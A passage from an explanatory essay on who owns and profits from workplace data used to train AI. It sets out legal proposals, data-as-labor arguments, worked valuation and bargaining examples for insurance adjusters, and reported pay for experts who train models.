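Kim and Leavitt (2026), in *Data Rights for Workers*, have less confidence in individual rights. Eighteen of 19 recent state privacy laws left workers out, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2026), which summarizes their argument. Kim and Leavitt argue that adding workers to these laws would not protect them enough, because the laws were written for consumers. A customer who dislikes a shop's data policy can usually go elsewhere, but a worker may depend on her employer for income and health care.

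Deletion rights also fit employment badly, because employers need complete personnel records. The consumer laws don't cover data without names, which a company can still use against its workforce, for example to watch for signs of union organizing. The same gap affects AI training. If the insurer removes the adjusters' names from its files, each adjuster may have no right to object, even though the model can still learn from all of them.

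Kim and Leavitt want the law to recognize workers' collective interest in data and give workers a say in how firms use it. For instance, a union representative might see the data behind pay decisions and press the company to justify what it collects. Kim and Leavitt point to a German law that makes employers consult workers about planned changes in technology, and suggest that US states experiment with rules for particular industries.

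They don't set out a detailed model, which leaves open how much power workers would have. A duty to consult can delay a project, whereas a duty to reach agreement could stop it. The Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions* points out that even unionized American workers lack a guaranteed right to bargain over automated management systems. Collective rights would also do little for an adjuster who wants to leave with her own model, and a collective agreement might even restrict what she could sell.

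Another option is to ban some personal data from being signed away at all. Dubal's *Data Laws at Work* (2025) supports such bans, according to a review on Jotwell. They would protect people who are in no position to refuse a bad offer, but nobody could earn income from licensing that data.

### The default, and what would change it

In the United States, Europe and China, the employer normally holds the recording because it runs the systems that make it. American employers can usually train AI models on the recording unless a contract or a specific law forbids this. European employers need a legal basis for doing so and may have to defend it. Chinese employers also face legal limits, but workers have trouble proving a breach. Whoever builds the model generally keeps it, and workers don't automatically get a share in any of the three places.

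A page of contract terms could change most of this. The insurer could let the adjuster train a model on her own claims, with names and trade secrets removed, and take that model with her when she leaves. It could also promise not to train on her files without a separate agreement, and to delete any model trained in breach of that promise. She would have the best chance of getting these terms after she had become hard to replace but before the insurer had recorded much of what she knew. These rights are supposed to give workers bargaining power, but an average adjuster applying for a job would already need some to get them, because the insurer could hire somebody who didn't ask for them.

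A statute could give those rights to everyone. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends that China require employers to get explicit approval for collecting personal data, instead of hiding the request in employment contracts, and to let workers see their data even after they leave. To support personal models, a law would also have to cover training and the use of files in AI skills, let workers reuse the data they receive, and forbid employers from making approval a condition of the job. Otherwise, an adjuster who wanted to keep her files out of the insurer's AI would have to give up her salary.

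## Data as labor: the argument for paying people, and what they are paid

An employer that records its staff gets the value of the recording on top of the work it has already paid for. In his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected to a wider version of this arrangement, in which internet companies collected valuable information from almost everyone and gave free services in return. Lanier thought the middle class would shrink as software built on that information took over more jobs. He wanted people to be paid each time somebody benefited from information they had supplied.

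In the interview *Jaron Lanier wants to build a new middle class on micropayments* (Been, 2013), Lanier proposes paying translators whose work is used by automatic translation programs, which learn from phrases that people have translated. A translator would get a small royalty each time a program used one of her phrases. These royalties would build up over her lifetime, so her freelance work would bring her "not just income but also wealth". The plan relies on two-way links, an idea that Ted Nelson developed in the 1960s. Today, a web page can link to another without the second page's owner finding out. If every link also ran backward, people could see who was using their information and charge for it.

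A language model contains no such links, and nobody can tell from its weights which translator's work it learned a phrase from. Lanier's royalties would therefore require a way to estimate each person's contribution and a reason for the company to pay for it.

### Why a few buyers may get too little good data

Five years later, Lanier and four co-authors developed the economic case in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff et al., 2018), which contrasts two attitudes to data. People who treat data as capital see it as a by-product of what consumers do online, which belongs to whichever company collects it. In their view, the rewards go to companies to encourage innovation, and people who lose their jobs to AI might live on a basic income. People who treat data as labor think it should mainly benefit those who produce it. They expect payment to encourage more and better data,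 and "data jobs" to provide income and self-respect. Lanier and his co-authors admit that this contrast is too simple, because an AI system also needs computers, programmers and a company to record and organize the data.

Their economic argument concerns monopsony, a market in which one buyer or a few can set the price. Suppose a company pays ten translators $10 an hour each, and an eleventh will work only for $11. If it has to pay everyone the same, hiring her raises its hourly bill by $21, from $100 to $121. It will turn her down even if her work is worth $18 an hour, although both would gain from a deal at $11. The company therefore gets fewer translations, though it pays less for each one.

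Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues cite an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short online tasks, in which raising pay by 1% attracted well under 1% more work, so an employer there could cut pay and lose few workers. They found an even weaker response among people whom Microsoft rewarded with loyalty points for searching on Bing. The Bing result may support their case less than they suggest, because people may have only so many things to look up, in which case paying them more wouldn't produce much more data.

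The argument is stronger for data about work. Free services produce plenty of information about what people watch and buy, but workers expect to be paid for what they know, and firms don't want to give away their internal records. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues thought AI companies were avoiding the people with the most expertise. The companies instead got labels from low-paid workers with little context, or for free from language learners on Duolingo.

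In an extract from *Radical Markets* (2018), the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl point out that British wages hardly rose in the early Industrial Revolution, despite better technology, and that both wages and productivity grew faster once unions could resist employers. They concede that much else was changing at the time. They also concede that a single user can't credibly threaten to withdraw her data from Facebook or Google, so they propose unions that could organize data strikes.

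### Objections to paying for data

Critics say one person's data adds almost nothing to a system trained on millions of people's. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues accept that extra data soon stops helping with a fixed problem, such as estimating an average. But they argue that more data also lets AI attempt harder tasks, some of which it can't begin without many examples. The value of additional data might then fall slowly, or even rise.

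That reply is persuasive about the contributors as a group, but it doesn't show that any one person's data matters. A company might pay a lot for a million more insurance claims and still not notice whether the adjuster's 6,000 were among them.

The writer Evgeny Morozov raised a different problem. Taxi drivers will lose their jobs to self-driving cars, he argued, and it is hard to see why anyone would owe them royalties unless they helped make the cars' maps. Lanier answered that streets keep changing, so someone will always have to report new potholes, and that these reports will be worth more when fewer people supply them. He didn't claim that taxi drivers would be the ones to benefit ("There won't be cabbies"). The price of a report would also stay low if any passing cyclist could make one, or if the cars could detect potholes themselves.

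Data also differs from ordinary labor because people can reuse it without using it up. A taxi driver's customers need her for every trip, but once a company has a copy of the adjuster's claims, it can train ten models on them without asking the adjuster again. Some economists would take this as a reason to make copying cheap, since another use of the same file takes nothing away from anyone. Posner and Weyl's proposal partly addresses this, because they think a data union might share its members' data with many companies instead of letting one hoard it.

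Data can be reused, and this weakens the comparison with labor most in bargaining. Strikers can withhold next month's work, and the employer can't reuse last month's work in its place. A company that already has a seller's old data can keep using it, so it may lose very little if she refuses to supply more.

Payment might also encourage surveillance. Lanier says in the interview that if a street camera recognizes someone walking past, that person should be owed money. This would make surveillance more expensive, so operators might install fewer cameras. But it could also make people more willing to accept cameras, particularly people who need the money. People who can't refuse to be filmed would still have no leverage, even if they were paid.

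### Measuring one person's contribution

Suppose a company trains a claims model on the files of three adjusters. Ana and Ben specialize in storm damage, and Chloe specializes in fires. A model trained on either Ana's or Ben's files alone is worth 60 to the company. A model trained on both is worth only 70, because their knowledge largely overlaps. Chloe's files add 20 to the value of any model, so a model trained on all three adjusters' files is worth 90.

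One measure is leave-one-out value, which is how much less the model is worth without a person's data. The model is worth 90 with everyone's files and 80 without Ana's, so her leave-one-out value is 10. Ben's is also 10 and Chloe's is 20. These add up to 40, so this measure leaves the other 50 unassigned.

The Shapley value, the averaging rule that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig applied to the café chain, assigns credit for all of it. It works out as follows for the three adjusters.

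| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds | Chloe adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Ana, Chloe, Ben | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Ben, Ana, Chloe | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Ben, Chloe, Ana | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Chloe, Ana, Ben | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| **Average** | **35** | **35** | **20** |

Chloe contributes the most of the adjusters by leave-one-out value but the least by Shapley value. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide money a company has already agreed to pay. Leave-one-out value is closer to what a person could get by bargaining, because it is what the company loses if she alone refuses. If the company already has Ben's and Chloe's files, adding Ana's gains it 10, and splitting that equally would give her 5. Her Shapley value is 35, but she would get that much only if something made the company pay it.

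The company would lose only 10 if either Ana or Ben refused alone, but 70 if they refused together, because neither could then replace the other.

Exact calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of people grows. With three people, the company has to know the value of seven models, one for each combination of their files. With 30 people, there are more than a billion combinations. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues hoped to use methods that estimate how a piece of data changes a model's predictions without retraining the model each time, and were working on this at Microsoft. They warned that many difficulties remained. One is that a contribution has no single value, because the worth of Ana's files depends on whether the company also has Ben's.

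### What experts earn for training AI

AI companies now pay for much of the expert knowledge that Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues thought the companies were missing. Josh Dzieza reported in a 2026 investigation for The Verge (published in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") that the companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. The companies need these criteria because the quality of a financial analysis or an advertisement can't be tested automatically, the way a computer program's can.

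One of them, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had lost her content marketing work to AI. Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, hired her after an AI interviewed her. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a long list of criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours. She had to install monitoring software and never learned who the client was. The project stopped two days after she began, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. When Mercor next offered her work, it asked her to join an introductory call 45 minutes after signing the contract, on a Sunday evening.

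Advertised pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from October, gives rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a commercial job board, put the median advertised rate at $50 on December 5, 2026, with most jobs between $35 and $150. The same board's *The AI Training Rate Card* shows that pay also varies greatly by platform. For legal, medical and financial work open to US residents, the median was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Some of that gap must reflect differences between the jobs, since the category mixes several professions.

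The advertised $50 an hour is more than the median claims adjuster's salary, which works out at about $37.50 an hour over a full working year, but a contractor may have no work the following week. Mercor's listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week and says that projects may end early. Someone who worked 15 hours every week of the year at $55 an hour would make about $43,000, a little over half of the adjuster's salary. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed report on US data workers, lists unpaid training, waiting for tasks and sudden loss of access among workers' complaints.

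In late 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 people at its peak, according to Futurism. It then offered them very similar work at a starting rate of $16 an hour instead of $21. Mercor justified the lower rate by promising steadier work and more hours. Contractors could decline the offer, but Mercor was recruiting for the replacement project from a pool of thousands.

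The attorney paid $400 an hour is in a better position. She has clients who would pay well for the same hour, and the AI company has to match them, so her fallback under the bargaining rule is high. That probably explains her rate better than any power to hold up the training of a model. If ordinary legal fees fell because AI could do more legal work, her rate for training AI would probably fall too, even if her knowledge were just as useful. Katya was in a worse position because she had already lost her other work to AI.

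Peter Valdes-Dapena, a car journalist who lost his job in 2024, now critiques AI-written news articles for Mercor. When the Wall Street Journal asked him about helping to automate his old occupation, he said that AI would continue even if he stopped, according to Tangermann's *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*. He is very likely right. Sara Kubik, a lawyer in the same article, said the work had taught her AI's limitations, which suggests that demand for some experts could continue for a while.

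The market is growing. Data annotator is fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing US jobs, according to PYMNTS, and experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform. But this growth doesn't protect a particular specialist. In an extract from his investigation on Longreads, Dzieza mentions a playwright who makes $10,000 a month, and argues that each job lasts only until machines can imitate the skill. A company can also keep using Katya's criteria to grade new answers long after paying her for the hours she spent writing them. In *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, Malone (2026) raises the related worry that organizations may lose knowledge that experienced staff used to pass on.

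### Phone calls, books and resold speech

Other people sell records of things they were doing anyway. In September 2025, an app called Neon became one of the most downloaded in Apple's US store by paying people for recordings of their phone calls, which it sold to AI companies. TechCrunch reported that it paid 30 cents a minute for calls between two Neon users and up to $30 a day for calls to others. Its terms gave it an irrevocable, royalty-free license to the recordings. Within days, TechCrunch found a flaw that let users listen to other people's calls, and Neon took the app offline. Users who then regretted selling could stop recording, but the license gave them no right to take back the recordings they had already sold.

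Owners of large data collections have been paid more. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Google's agreement with Reddit was reportedly worth about $60 million a year. The Reddit agreement treated posts as capital, so the money went to the company and not to the people who wrote them.

Authors have a stronger legal claim than Reddit's users, because they usually hold the copyright in their books. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its nonfiction authors $2,500 a title to let an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, train on their books for three years, and the publisher would receive the same amount. Authors could refuse, and some did, but the buyer could still license other books on similar subjects.

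The largest payment to authors came from a lawsuit. In July 2026, a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them, according to AP (2026). Some class members objected that the payout was too small, but the judge rejected their objection (TechSpot, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*, 2026).

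The $3,000 reflected what Anthropic stood to lose at trial rather than a market price for training on a book. An earlier judge in the case, William Alsup, had ruled that training on copyrighted books was legal but that acquiring pirated copies was not. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each willfully infringed work, or about $72 billion for 482,000 books. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that bought the books would not face that threat and might owe an author no more than her usual royalty on one copy. Other courts may disagree, which gives AI companies some reason to keep paying for licenses.

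Karya, an Indian nonprofit, comes closest to Lanier's plan. It pays people, many of them in rural areas, to do tasks on a phone, such as reading sentences aloud in their own languages. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Karya paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. Karya also treats the workers as owners of the data and passes on the proceeds when it resells their recordings, so they gain from the reuse that weakens most data sellers.

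This works because Karya keeps control of the recordings and sells them more than once. If its first customer could pass copies to everyone else, later customers would have no reason to pay. The workers also depend on Karya choosing to share the money. Tens of millions of people speak Kannada, one of the languages it has recorded, so a speaker who held out for $10 an hour would be easy to replace.

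### Whether any seller could have stopped the buyer

| Seller | What the money is for | How long it continues | What the buyer could do if one seller refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hired through Mercor | New work | For the hours worked | Hire another expert |
| Neon user | Recordings of ordinary calls | One payment for each recording | Buy other people's calls |
| HarperCollins author | An existing book | One fee for three years | License a different book |
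| News Corp | An archive and new articles | Five years | Use other news, but lose several major newspapers |
| Author in the Anthropic settlement | Past use of a pirated copy | One payment | Settle with the rest of the class |
| Karya worker | New recordings | Hourly pay, and a share of resales | Record another speaker |

No individual in the table could have stopped the buyer by refusing. News Corp had some leverage because it controlled many publications and kept producing new articles. The authors had some leverage because their lawsuit joined hundreds of thousands of claims. Anthropic could have settled any one of them for a trivial sum. In both cases, the buyer faced a large loss from a single opponent. Posner and Weyl expected that social media users would need to combine in this way.

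A continuing payment doesn't necessarily give people more power, either. Karya's workers get a share of later sales but have no obvious way to prevent those sales. An attorney paid by the hour gets nothing later but can turn down the next project for better-paid work. The adjuster could have to choose between royalties and payment up front if an AI company offered to buy her old claims and her insurer allowed the sale. Royalties would protect her if the data turned out to be more valuable than she had guessed, but they would end if the company soon stopped using her files. As with renting out her model, she might do better to ask for most of the money up front.

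## Why separate owners can weaken one another's position

If a company already has Ben's files, it loses little when Ana withholds hers, as in the earlier example of two adjusters who both specialize in storm damage. Stronger property rights for Ana would not help, because Ben could still sell. Economists call this a data externality because one person's sale changes what other people can get for their data. The premise that a buyer loses something when one seller refuses, even though other sellers exist, depends on the size of this effect. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen and colleagues asked workers which rights they wanted over their work data, then modeled how each kind of right would affect their pay and found that the one workers liked best can leave all of them worse off.

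### What workers want once they know about the recordings

The survey of employed Americans in the study's 2025 draft was also an experiment. The researchers randomly assigned each person to watch one of two captioned animations, each about two minutes long. Both explained that AI can handle customer calls, file expense reports and make slides. Only one added that AI can learn these skills from recordings of people at work, that employers own the recordings, and that the AI can go on using a person's expertise after they leave. Any difference between the groups should come from this added explanation, not from hearing that AI can do office work. The sample was unusual in some ways; for example, 72% of participants managed at least one person.

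The researchers also asked about five ways of sharing knowledge with an employer, such as documenting work in detail or accepting more monitoring. On average, the informed group was unwilling to do 17.2% of these things, compared with 12.8% for people who saw the video without the explanation. Informed workers were also somewhat more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could be due to chance. These answers describe only intentions. The March 2026 version has stronger evidence, because informed participants more often turned down the real $10 bonus described earlier. They were also less willing to take future surveys at the usual pay, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute.

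Another question in the 2025 draft bears more directly on competition between sellers. The researchers asked what people would charge for a 100-minute survey that would help train an AI to answer as they would. They reminded about half of them, chosen at random, that the researchers might use other people's data if the price was too high. Among people who had not seen the explanation, the average price was $49 without the reminder and $37 with it. Among those who had seen it, the average was about $63 without the reminder and about $42 with it. Cullen and colleagues treat these results as suggestive because the prices varied a lot. The results fit the idea that knowing your data is valuable doesn't help much if you expect somebody else to sell.

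The researchers asked only the informed group about policy. In their chart, 63.8% supported a right for each worker to sell or withhold her own data, although the figure in the draft's text is about 70%. Joint control by everyone in the same role had 46.0% support, and a ban on using work data to develop AI had 45.7%. Joint control also had the most opponents, at 16.6%. Support was not very intense for any of these policies. On average, people would have given up 2.1% of their salary for individual ownership and 1.1% for joint ownership.

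### Three adjusters under four sets of rules

The model has one firm, several workers and two periods. In the first period, the workers do their jobs and the firm may record them. In the second, an AI trained on the recordings can fill any of the jobs, and each job yields the worker's output or the AI's, whichever is larger. A contract can't specify how much of her know-how a worker must reveal, because the firm doesn't know what she knows until it has recorded her. Second-period pay can't be fixed in advance either, so she bargains over it after she has revealed her knowledge.

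Pay follows the bargaining rule from the beginning, with each worker's own fallback at zero. The rules about data determine what the firm has left if talks fail:

- **No recording.** There is no AI, so the firm gets nothing from an empty job.
- **Firm ownership.** The firm keeps an AI trained on everyone's data, including the data of a worker who leaves. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes the same situation: a worker keeps her knowledge and judgment, but whatever she has already expressed at work may stay in use without her.
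- **Individual ownership.** The firm loses the worker and her data, but keeps whatever AI it can train on her colleagues' data.
- **Collective ownership.** The workers bargain together, and the firm loses all of them and all of their data.

Suppose three adjusters each produce 100, and each side gets half of any gain. Their knowledge overlaps completely, so any one adjuster's data is enough to train an AI worth 60. As in the opening example, each earns 50 without recording and 20 if the firm owns the AI.

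Under individual ownership, an adjuster's second-period pay is

*½ × (the firm's total output with her and her data − its total output without either)*

The three jobs yield 300 with her and 260 without her, because an AI trained on a colleague's data would do her job and yield 60, while the other two adjusters would still produce 200. She therefore adds 40 and earns half of that, 20, which is what she would earn if she owned nothing. Under collective ownership, the firm would get nothing without an agreement, so the adjusters would together earn half of 300, or 50 each.

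In this example the AI never does any work, because the adjusters are still better at the job. The firm profits from it only because it makes each adjuster easier to replace. If the AI produces 120 per job, it does all three jobs. Output is then 360 whether or not any one adjuster supplies her data, so individual owners earn nothing. Collective owners share half of the 360 and earn 60 each.

The gain from acting together depends on who controls the data. Suppose the adjusters bargain as a union but the firm owns the AI worth 60. If they all stop work, the firm still gets 180 instead of 300. They can claim half of the difference, again 20 each. If the AI were worth 120, a strike would cost the firm nothing.

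#### When ownership makes everyone worse off

Cullen and colleagues prove that individual ownership leaves every worker worse off than having no AI if there are at least three workers, they are equally skilled, and their data are perfect substitutes, meaning that a second person's data adds nothing to the first's. The number of workers matters because, with only two, the firm would pay extra in the first period to get a second source of data.

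The result holds even if workers are strong negotiators. If each adjuster could claim the whole gain from agreement instead of half, she would earn 100 without AI. With individual ownership and an AI worth 60, she would earn only 40, because that is all the firm would lose without her.

Individual ownership still has one clear advantage over firm ownership in the model, since it gives nobody a reason to hide what she knows. Under firm ownership, hiding knowledge can raise an adjuster's earnings. Suppose the AI is worth 60% of the highest level of skill that any adjuster reveals. If all three reveal only half of their skill, the AI is worth 30 and each earns 35 in the second period instead of 20. But if one of them reveals everything, the AI is worth 60 again and the other two gain nothing by hiding their knowledge. Each therefore has less reason to hold back if she expects her colleagues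 to share.

Hiding also reduces output in the first period, so there is less to pay wages from. In the extreme case, where hiding puts no burden on workers and the AI is never better than a worker, people reveal nothing and both sides end up worse off than if the technology did not exist. A firm could then gain by promising not to train on its workers' data, if the workers believed the promise.

### When colleagues know different things

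Separate owners do better when each one's data adds something the others' data lacks. The table compares the three adjusters' second-period pay in two cases, one where their data overlaps completely and one where each person's data adds a fixed amount to the AI's value. The firm-ownership figures assume that nobody hides anything.

| What the data contributes | No recording | Firm ownership | Individual ownership | Collective ownership |
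|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one person's data gives an AI worth 60 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Any one person's data gives an AI worth 120 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Each person's data adds 20, for an AI worth 60 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Each person's data adds 40, for an AI worth 120 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Each person's data adds 60, for an AI worth 180 | 50 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

When each of the three adjusters' data adds 60 to the AI's value in every job, the AI is worth 180 per job. If one adjuster withdraws her data, that value falls to 120, and the firm loses 60 in each of the three jobs, or 180 in total. She can claim half of that total, so individual owners earn as much as collective owners.

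In a middle case, where each person's data adds 40, withdrawing one person's data leaves an AI worth 80, which can still do most of the absent adjuster's job. She earns 40, less than the 50 she earned before AI, even though nobody else could have supplied her knowledge. By the same formula, each person's data must add about 43 for individual owners to do better than they would without AI.

Real data probably overlaps only in part. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, mention a study of Amazon in which forecasts of a product's sales improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data. Suppose the value of adjusters' files followed that rule. With 100 equal contributors, removing one person's files would reduce the total value by about half a percent. The 100 separate losses add up to only about half of what the files are worth together. Sellers who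 each bargained over their own loss would have no claim on the other half.

An adjuster could improve her position by specializing, as Chloe did with fires. She would need a specialty that few others know but that matters in many claims. Such a specialty is hard to find, because one that pays well attracts other people.

### Prices that fall as other people sell

Research on privacy has found a similar problem among people who aren't colleagues and may never meet. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) studies online platforms that buy personal data to predict what users are like. A user's data also helps the platform make predictions about people who resemble her. Once enough of them have sold their data, she has little privacy left to protect, so she will accept a low price for hers.

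Under their formula, the price can fall quickly. Suppose Ana would want $100 to let a platform learn everything about her. Her data alone reveals only half of that, so she would sell it for $50. Ben, who has the same preferences, also sells his data, and the correlation between the two of them is 0.9, where 1 would make them identical. Ben's data alone reveals about 40% of everything about Ana. Her own data adds only another 22%, so the platform needs to pay her just $22. The same is true for Ben. The platform therefore gets both people's data for $44, less than the $50 it would have paid for one person's.

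This harms people who value their privacy highly the most. They lose some of it when others sell, whether or not they sell anything themselves, and nobody compensates them for that part of the loss. If enough people care strongly about privacy and resemble those who don't, closing the market would make people and platforms better off in total. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse, so having several AI companies compete for data may not be enough to raise its price.

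Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2022), in *The economics of social data*, study a company that buys data from consumers and resells it to firms. They find that similarities between consumers make their data cheaper to buy. With a suitable policy on hiding consumers' identities, the company can capture the full value of the information as the number of consumers becomes large.

These models are about privacy, so they apply to expertise only by analogy. An adjuster may not mind an insurer knowing how she values a kitchen, as long as she keeps her job. But in both settings, other people's sales reduce what a person can withhold, and she can't avoid the consequences by refusing to sell.

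The analogy is less useful for finding a remedy. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that an intermediary process each person's data to remove whatever it reveals about others. Doing this to claim files would remove the skills that adjusters share, which are probably most of what an insurer wants to buy. Each adjuster could then sell her unusual knowledge without hurting her colleagues, but somebody would have to stop the insurer from getting the shared skills elsewhere.

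### The case for letting everyone sell to everyone

Jones and Tonetti view individual ownership much more favorably. They start from the fact that data can be reused, which they call nonrivalry. If several companies each train skin cancer software on images from every hospital in the country, all the programs could be better than if each hospital kept its images to itself. A firm that owns data may still refuse to sell it, for fear of helping a competitor replace the firm. Consumers who owned the same data would not have this fear, so they would weigh the money against their privacy and sell to many buyers. In the paper's numerical examples, this brings consumption and welfare close to the best possible level across a wide range of assumptions.

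Much of the disagreement with Cullen and colleagues comes from what data does in each model. In Jones and Tonetti's simplest version, a firm's output is

*D^η × L*

where *D* is data, *L* is labor, and η (eta) measures how much data matters. If η is 0.1, ten times as much data raises output by about 26% with the same number of workers. Data is a complement to labor here, since it makes each worker more productive and is worthless without any. An AI that does the adjuster's job in her absence has no place in this equation. People who sell their driving records to a carmaker do not become worse at bargaining over their own wages.

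Jones and Tonetti mainly study which rules lead to the most useful sharing of data, while Cullen and colleagues also study who gets the gains. Their findings on sharing are closer than they first appear, because individual ownership in *Labor as Capital* also leads people to contribute everything they know and lets the firm make full use of AI. Output can therefore reach its maximum while the people who contributed their knowledge earn less than before.

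A third difference is the number of buyers. *Labor as Capital* has one firm, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume that a consumer can sell the same data to many firms and cannot commit to selling it to only one. An adjuster whose files were worth only $500 to each insurer could receive $10,000 by selling them to 20 insurers. As with Karya's recordings, this works only if buyers don't pass the files on.

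However, selling to many insurers has two drawbacks for her. Her colleagues can do the same, so if their data is a perfect substitute for hers, all 20 insurers will offer her nothing. The files she sells may also reduce what other employers would pay for her work. In the opening example, an employer with an AI worth 60 paid her 35 because a rival would have paid her 30. If the rival also bought an AI and cut its offer to 10, her employer would need to pay her only 25.

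The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. The definition of rivalry matters for expertise. Twenty insurers can all use the same method for detecting fraud, but only the first has an advantage over its competitors. An insurer might pay a lot for that advantage, but very little for the method once every other insurer has it.

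For work data, it seems reasonable to accept Jones and Tonetti's argument about output but to doubt that it shows sellers' pay will be protected. Their assumptions fit best where AI helps people do their jobs, as it did for most of the customer service agents in the earlier study, and badly where the buyer wants the data so it can employ fewer people.

### When finished models compete

Suppose that instead of selling raw data, each adjuster keeps hers private, trains a personal model on it and rents out the model's work. This avoids giving the insurer the data to train its own AI, at least until it has collected enough of the model's answers. But the models compete with one another more intensely than the adjusters did.

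A person's time is limited, which leaves work for others. Ana may be a better insurance adjuster than Ben, but if she can handle only 300 claims a year, the insurer needs Ben for the next 300. Ana's model has no such limit, because the insurer can run as many copies as it likes, each for little more than the cost of computing. A description of Cullen's course in Harvard Business School's *Navigating Your Worth* (2026) warns that data about a person's work allows others to duplicate her abilities cheaply, which may destroy their uniqueness and value if they are "unprotected". Ownership protects Ana's model against unauthorized copying, but she still has to compete with Ben's model.

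Suppose Ana's model saves the insurer $20 on each claim, Ben's saves $18, and each costs its owner $1 a claim to run. Ben will accept any price above $1 rather than earn nothing, and at $1 the insurer would come out $17 ahead. Ana has to offer at least as good a deal, so she can charge no more than $3. Her model saves $20, but her profit is only $2, the difference between what her model saves and what the next best one saves. If the models were equally good, neither owner would make a profit.

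Sundararajan warns that if people cannot claim some ownership of their own way of working, their skills may become commodities and they may lose the returns on them. Ana and Ben both have that ownership, and competition still takes away most of the return. Danielle Li, one of the economists behind *Labor as Capital*, gave workers related advice in the Financial Times. According to MIT News, she suggested building complementary skills or "finding ways to scale their expertise through AI systems", and pressing for payment for their work data and clearer rights over it. Scaling up is good advice for one adjuster who acts early, but if thousands follow it, they will all be offering unlimited amounts of much the same thing.

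Low prices could also reduce the supply of new knowledge. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) predicts that unless the people who produce information coordinate more, AI will worsen a market failure that concentrates wealth and may eventually wreck the shared stock of information. That collapse may not happen, though, because people also learn things for their employers, for their reputations and out of curiosity.

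Personal models don't have to be such close substitutes. An insurer might run Ana's and Ben's models on the same claim and send it to a person whenever the models disagree. If using both saved $24 a claim, Ana's model would add $6 to what Ben's saved alone, and Ben's would add $4 to what Ana's saved alone, so both owners could charge. The same would be true of owners whose models cover different regions or types of damage. An exclusive contract would help less. If Ana promised to serve only one insurer, its rivals could still rent Ben's model, so her promise would be worth at most about $2 a claim to that insurer.

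#### One star and ninety-nine colleagues

Price competition greatly benefits an expert who is clearly better than the rest. With her $2 margin, Ana makes $2 million on a million claims, while Ben makes nothing. Economists call this a superstar effect. When one seller can serve the whole market, a small difference in quality can produce a huge difference in income.

Inside a firm, separate owners might weaken one another's position if the AI copies the best worker, a case that Cullen and colleagues' model allows. Suppose an insurer has 100 adjusters. One produces 100 units of output, the other 99 produce 80 each, and the AI reaches 90% of the output of the best person whose data it has. The AI produces 90 units in any job if it has the top adjuster's data, but only 72 if it doesn't, which is less than any of the adjusters produce.

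If the star refuses, the insurer loses 28 in her own job and 10 in each of the other 99, or 1,018 in total. If they split this equally, she earns 509, about ten times what she earned before AI. Her colleagues, who each earned 40 before, now earn nothing because the AI outperforms them and their data adds nothing to it. The insurer's total pay bill falls from 4,010 to 509.

Her position is also fragile. If a second adjuster produces 100 too, the insurer needs only one of them to train the same AI, and each earns only 5. The star's leverage therefore depends mostly on how far ahead of the next person she is, which she cannot control and may be unable to find out.

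The 100 adjusters would earn more in total under collective ownership, but they would have to decide how to divide the money. With one star, total output is 9,010, of which the group would get 4,505. Equal shares would be about 45 each. Most of the adjusters would gain, but the star would earn less than her original 50 and far less than the 509 she could get alone. The group could instead pay her 509 and still have slightly more than 40 for each of the others, which nobody would have a reason to reject. To agree on this division, the group would have to know how much the star's data is worth and accept paying her more than twelve times as much as her colleagues. Cullen and colleagues assume a union without internal conflicts, but they acknowledge that differences in skill could cause serious ones.

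Even equally skilled adjusters would struggle to keep refusing as a group if the law let each of them sell their data separately. Suppose 100 adjusters produce 100 each and earn 50, and all refuse to supply their data. As in the three-person example, one person's data is enough for an AI worth 60. Once one adjuster sold, withholding the others' data would no longer keep the insurer from having that AI. The insurer could then cut the pay of each of the other 99 from 50 to 20, saving a total of 2,970. It could therefore offer the first seller many times her normal pay and still save money.

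## Data cooperatives and data trusts: what pooled control has achieved

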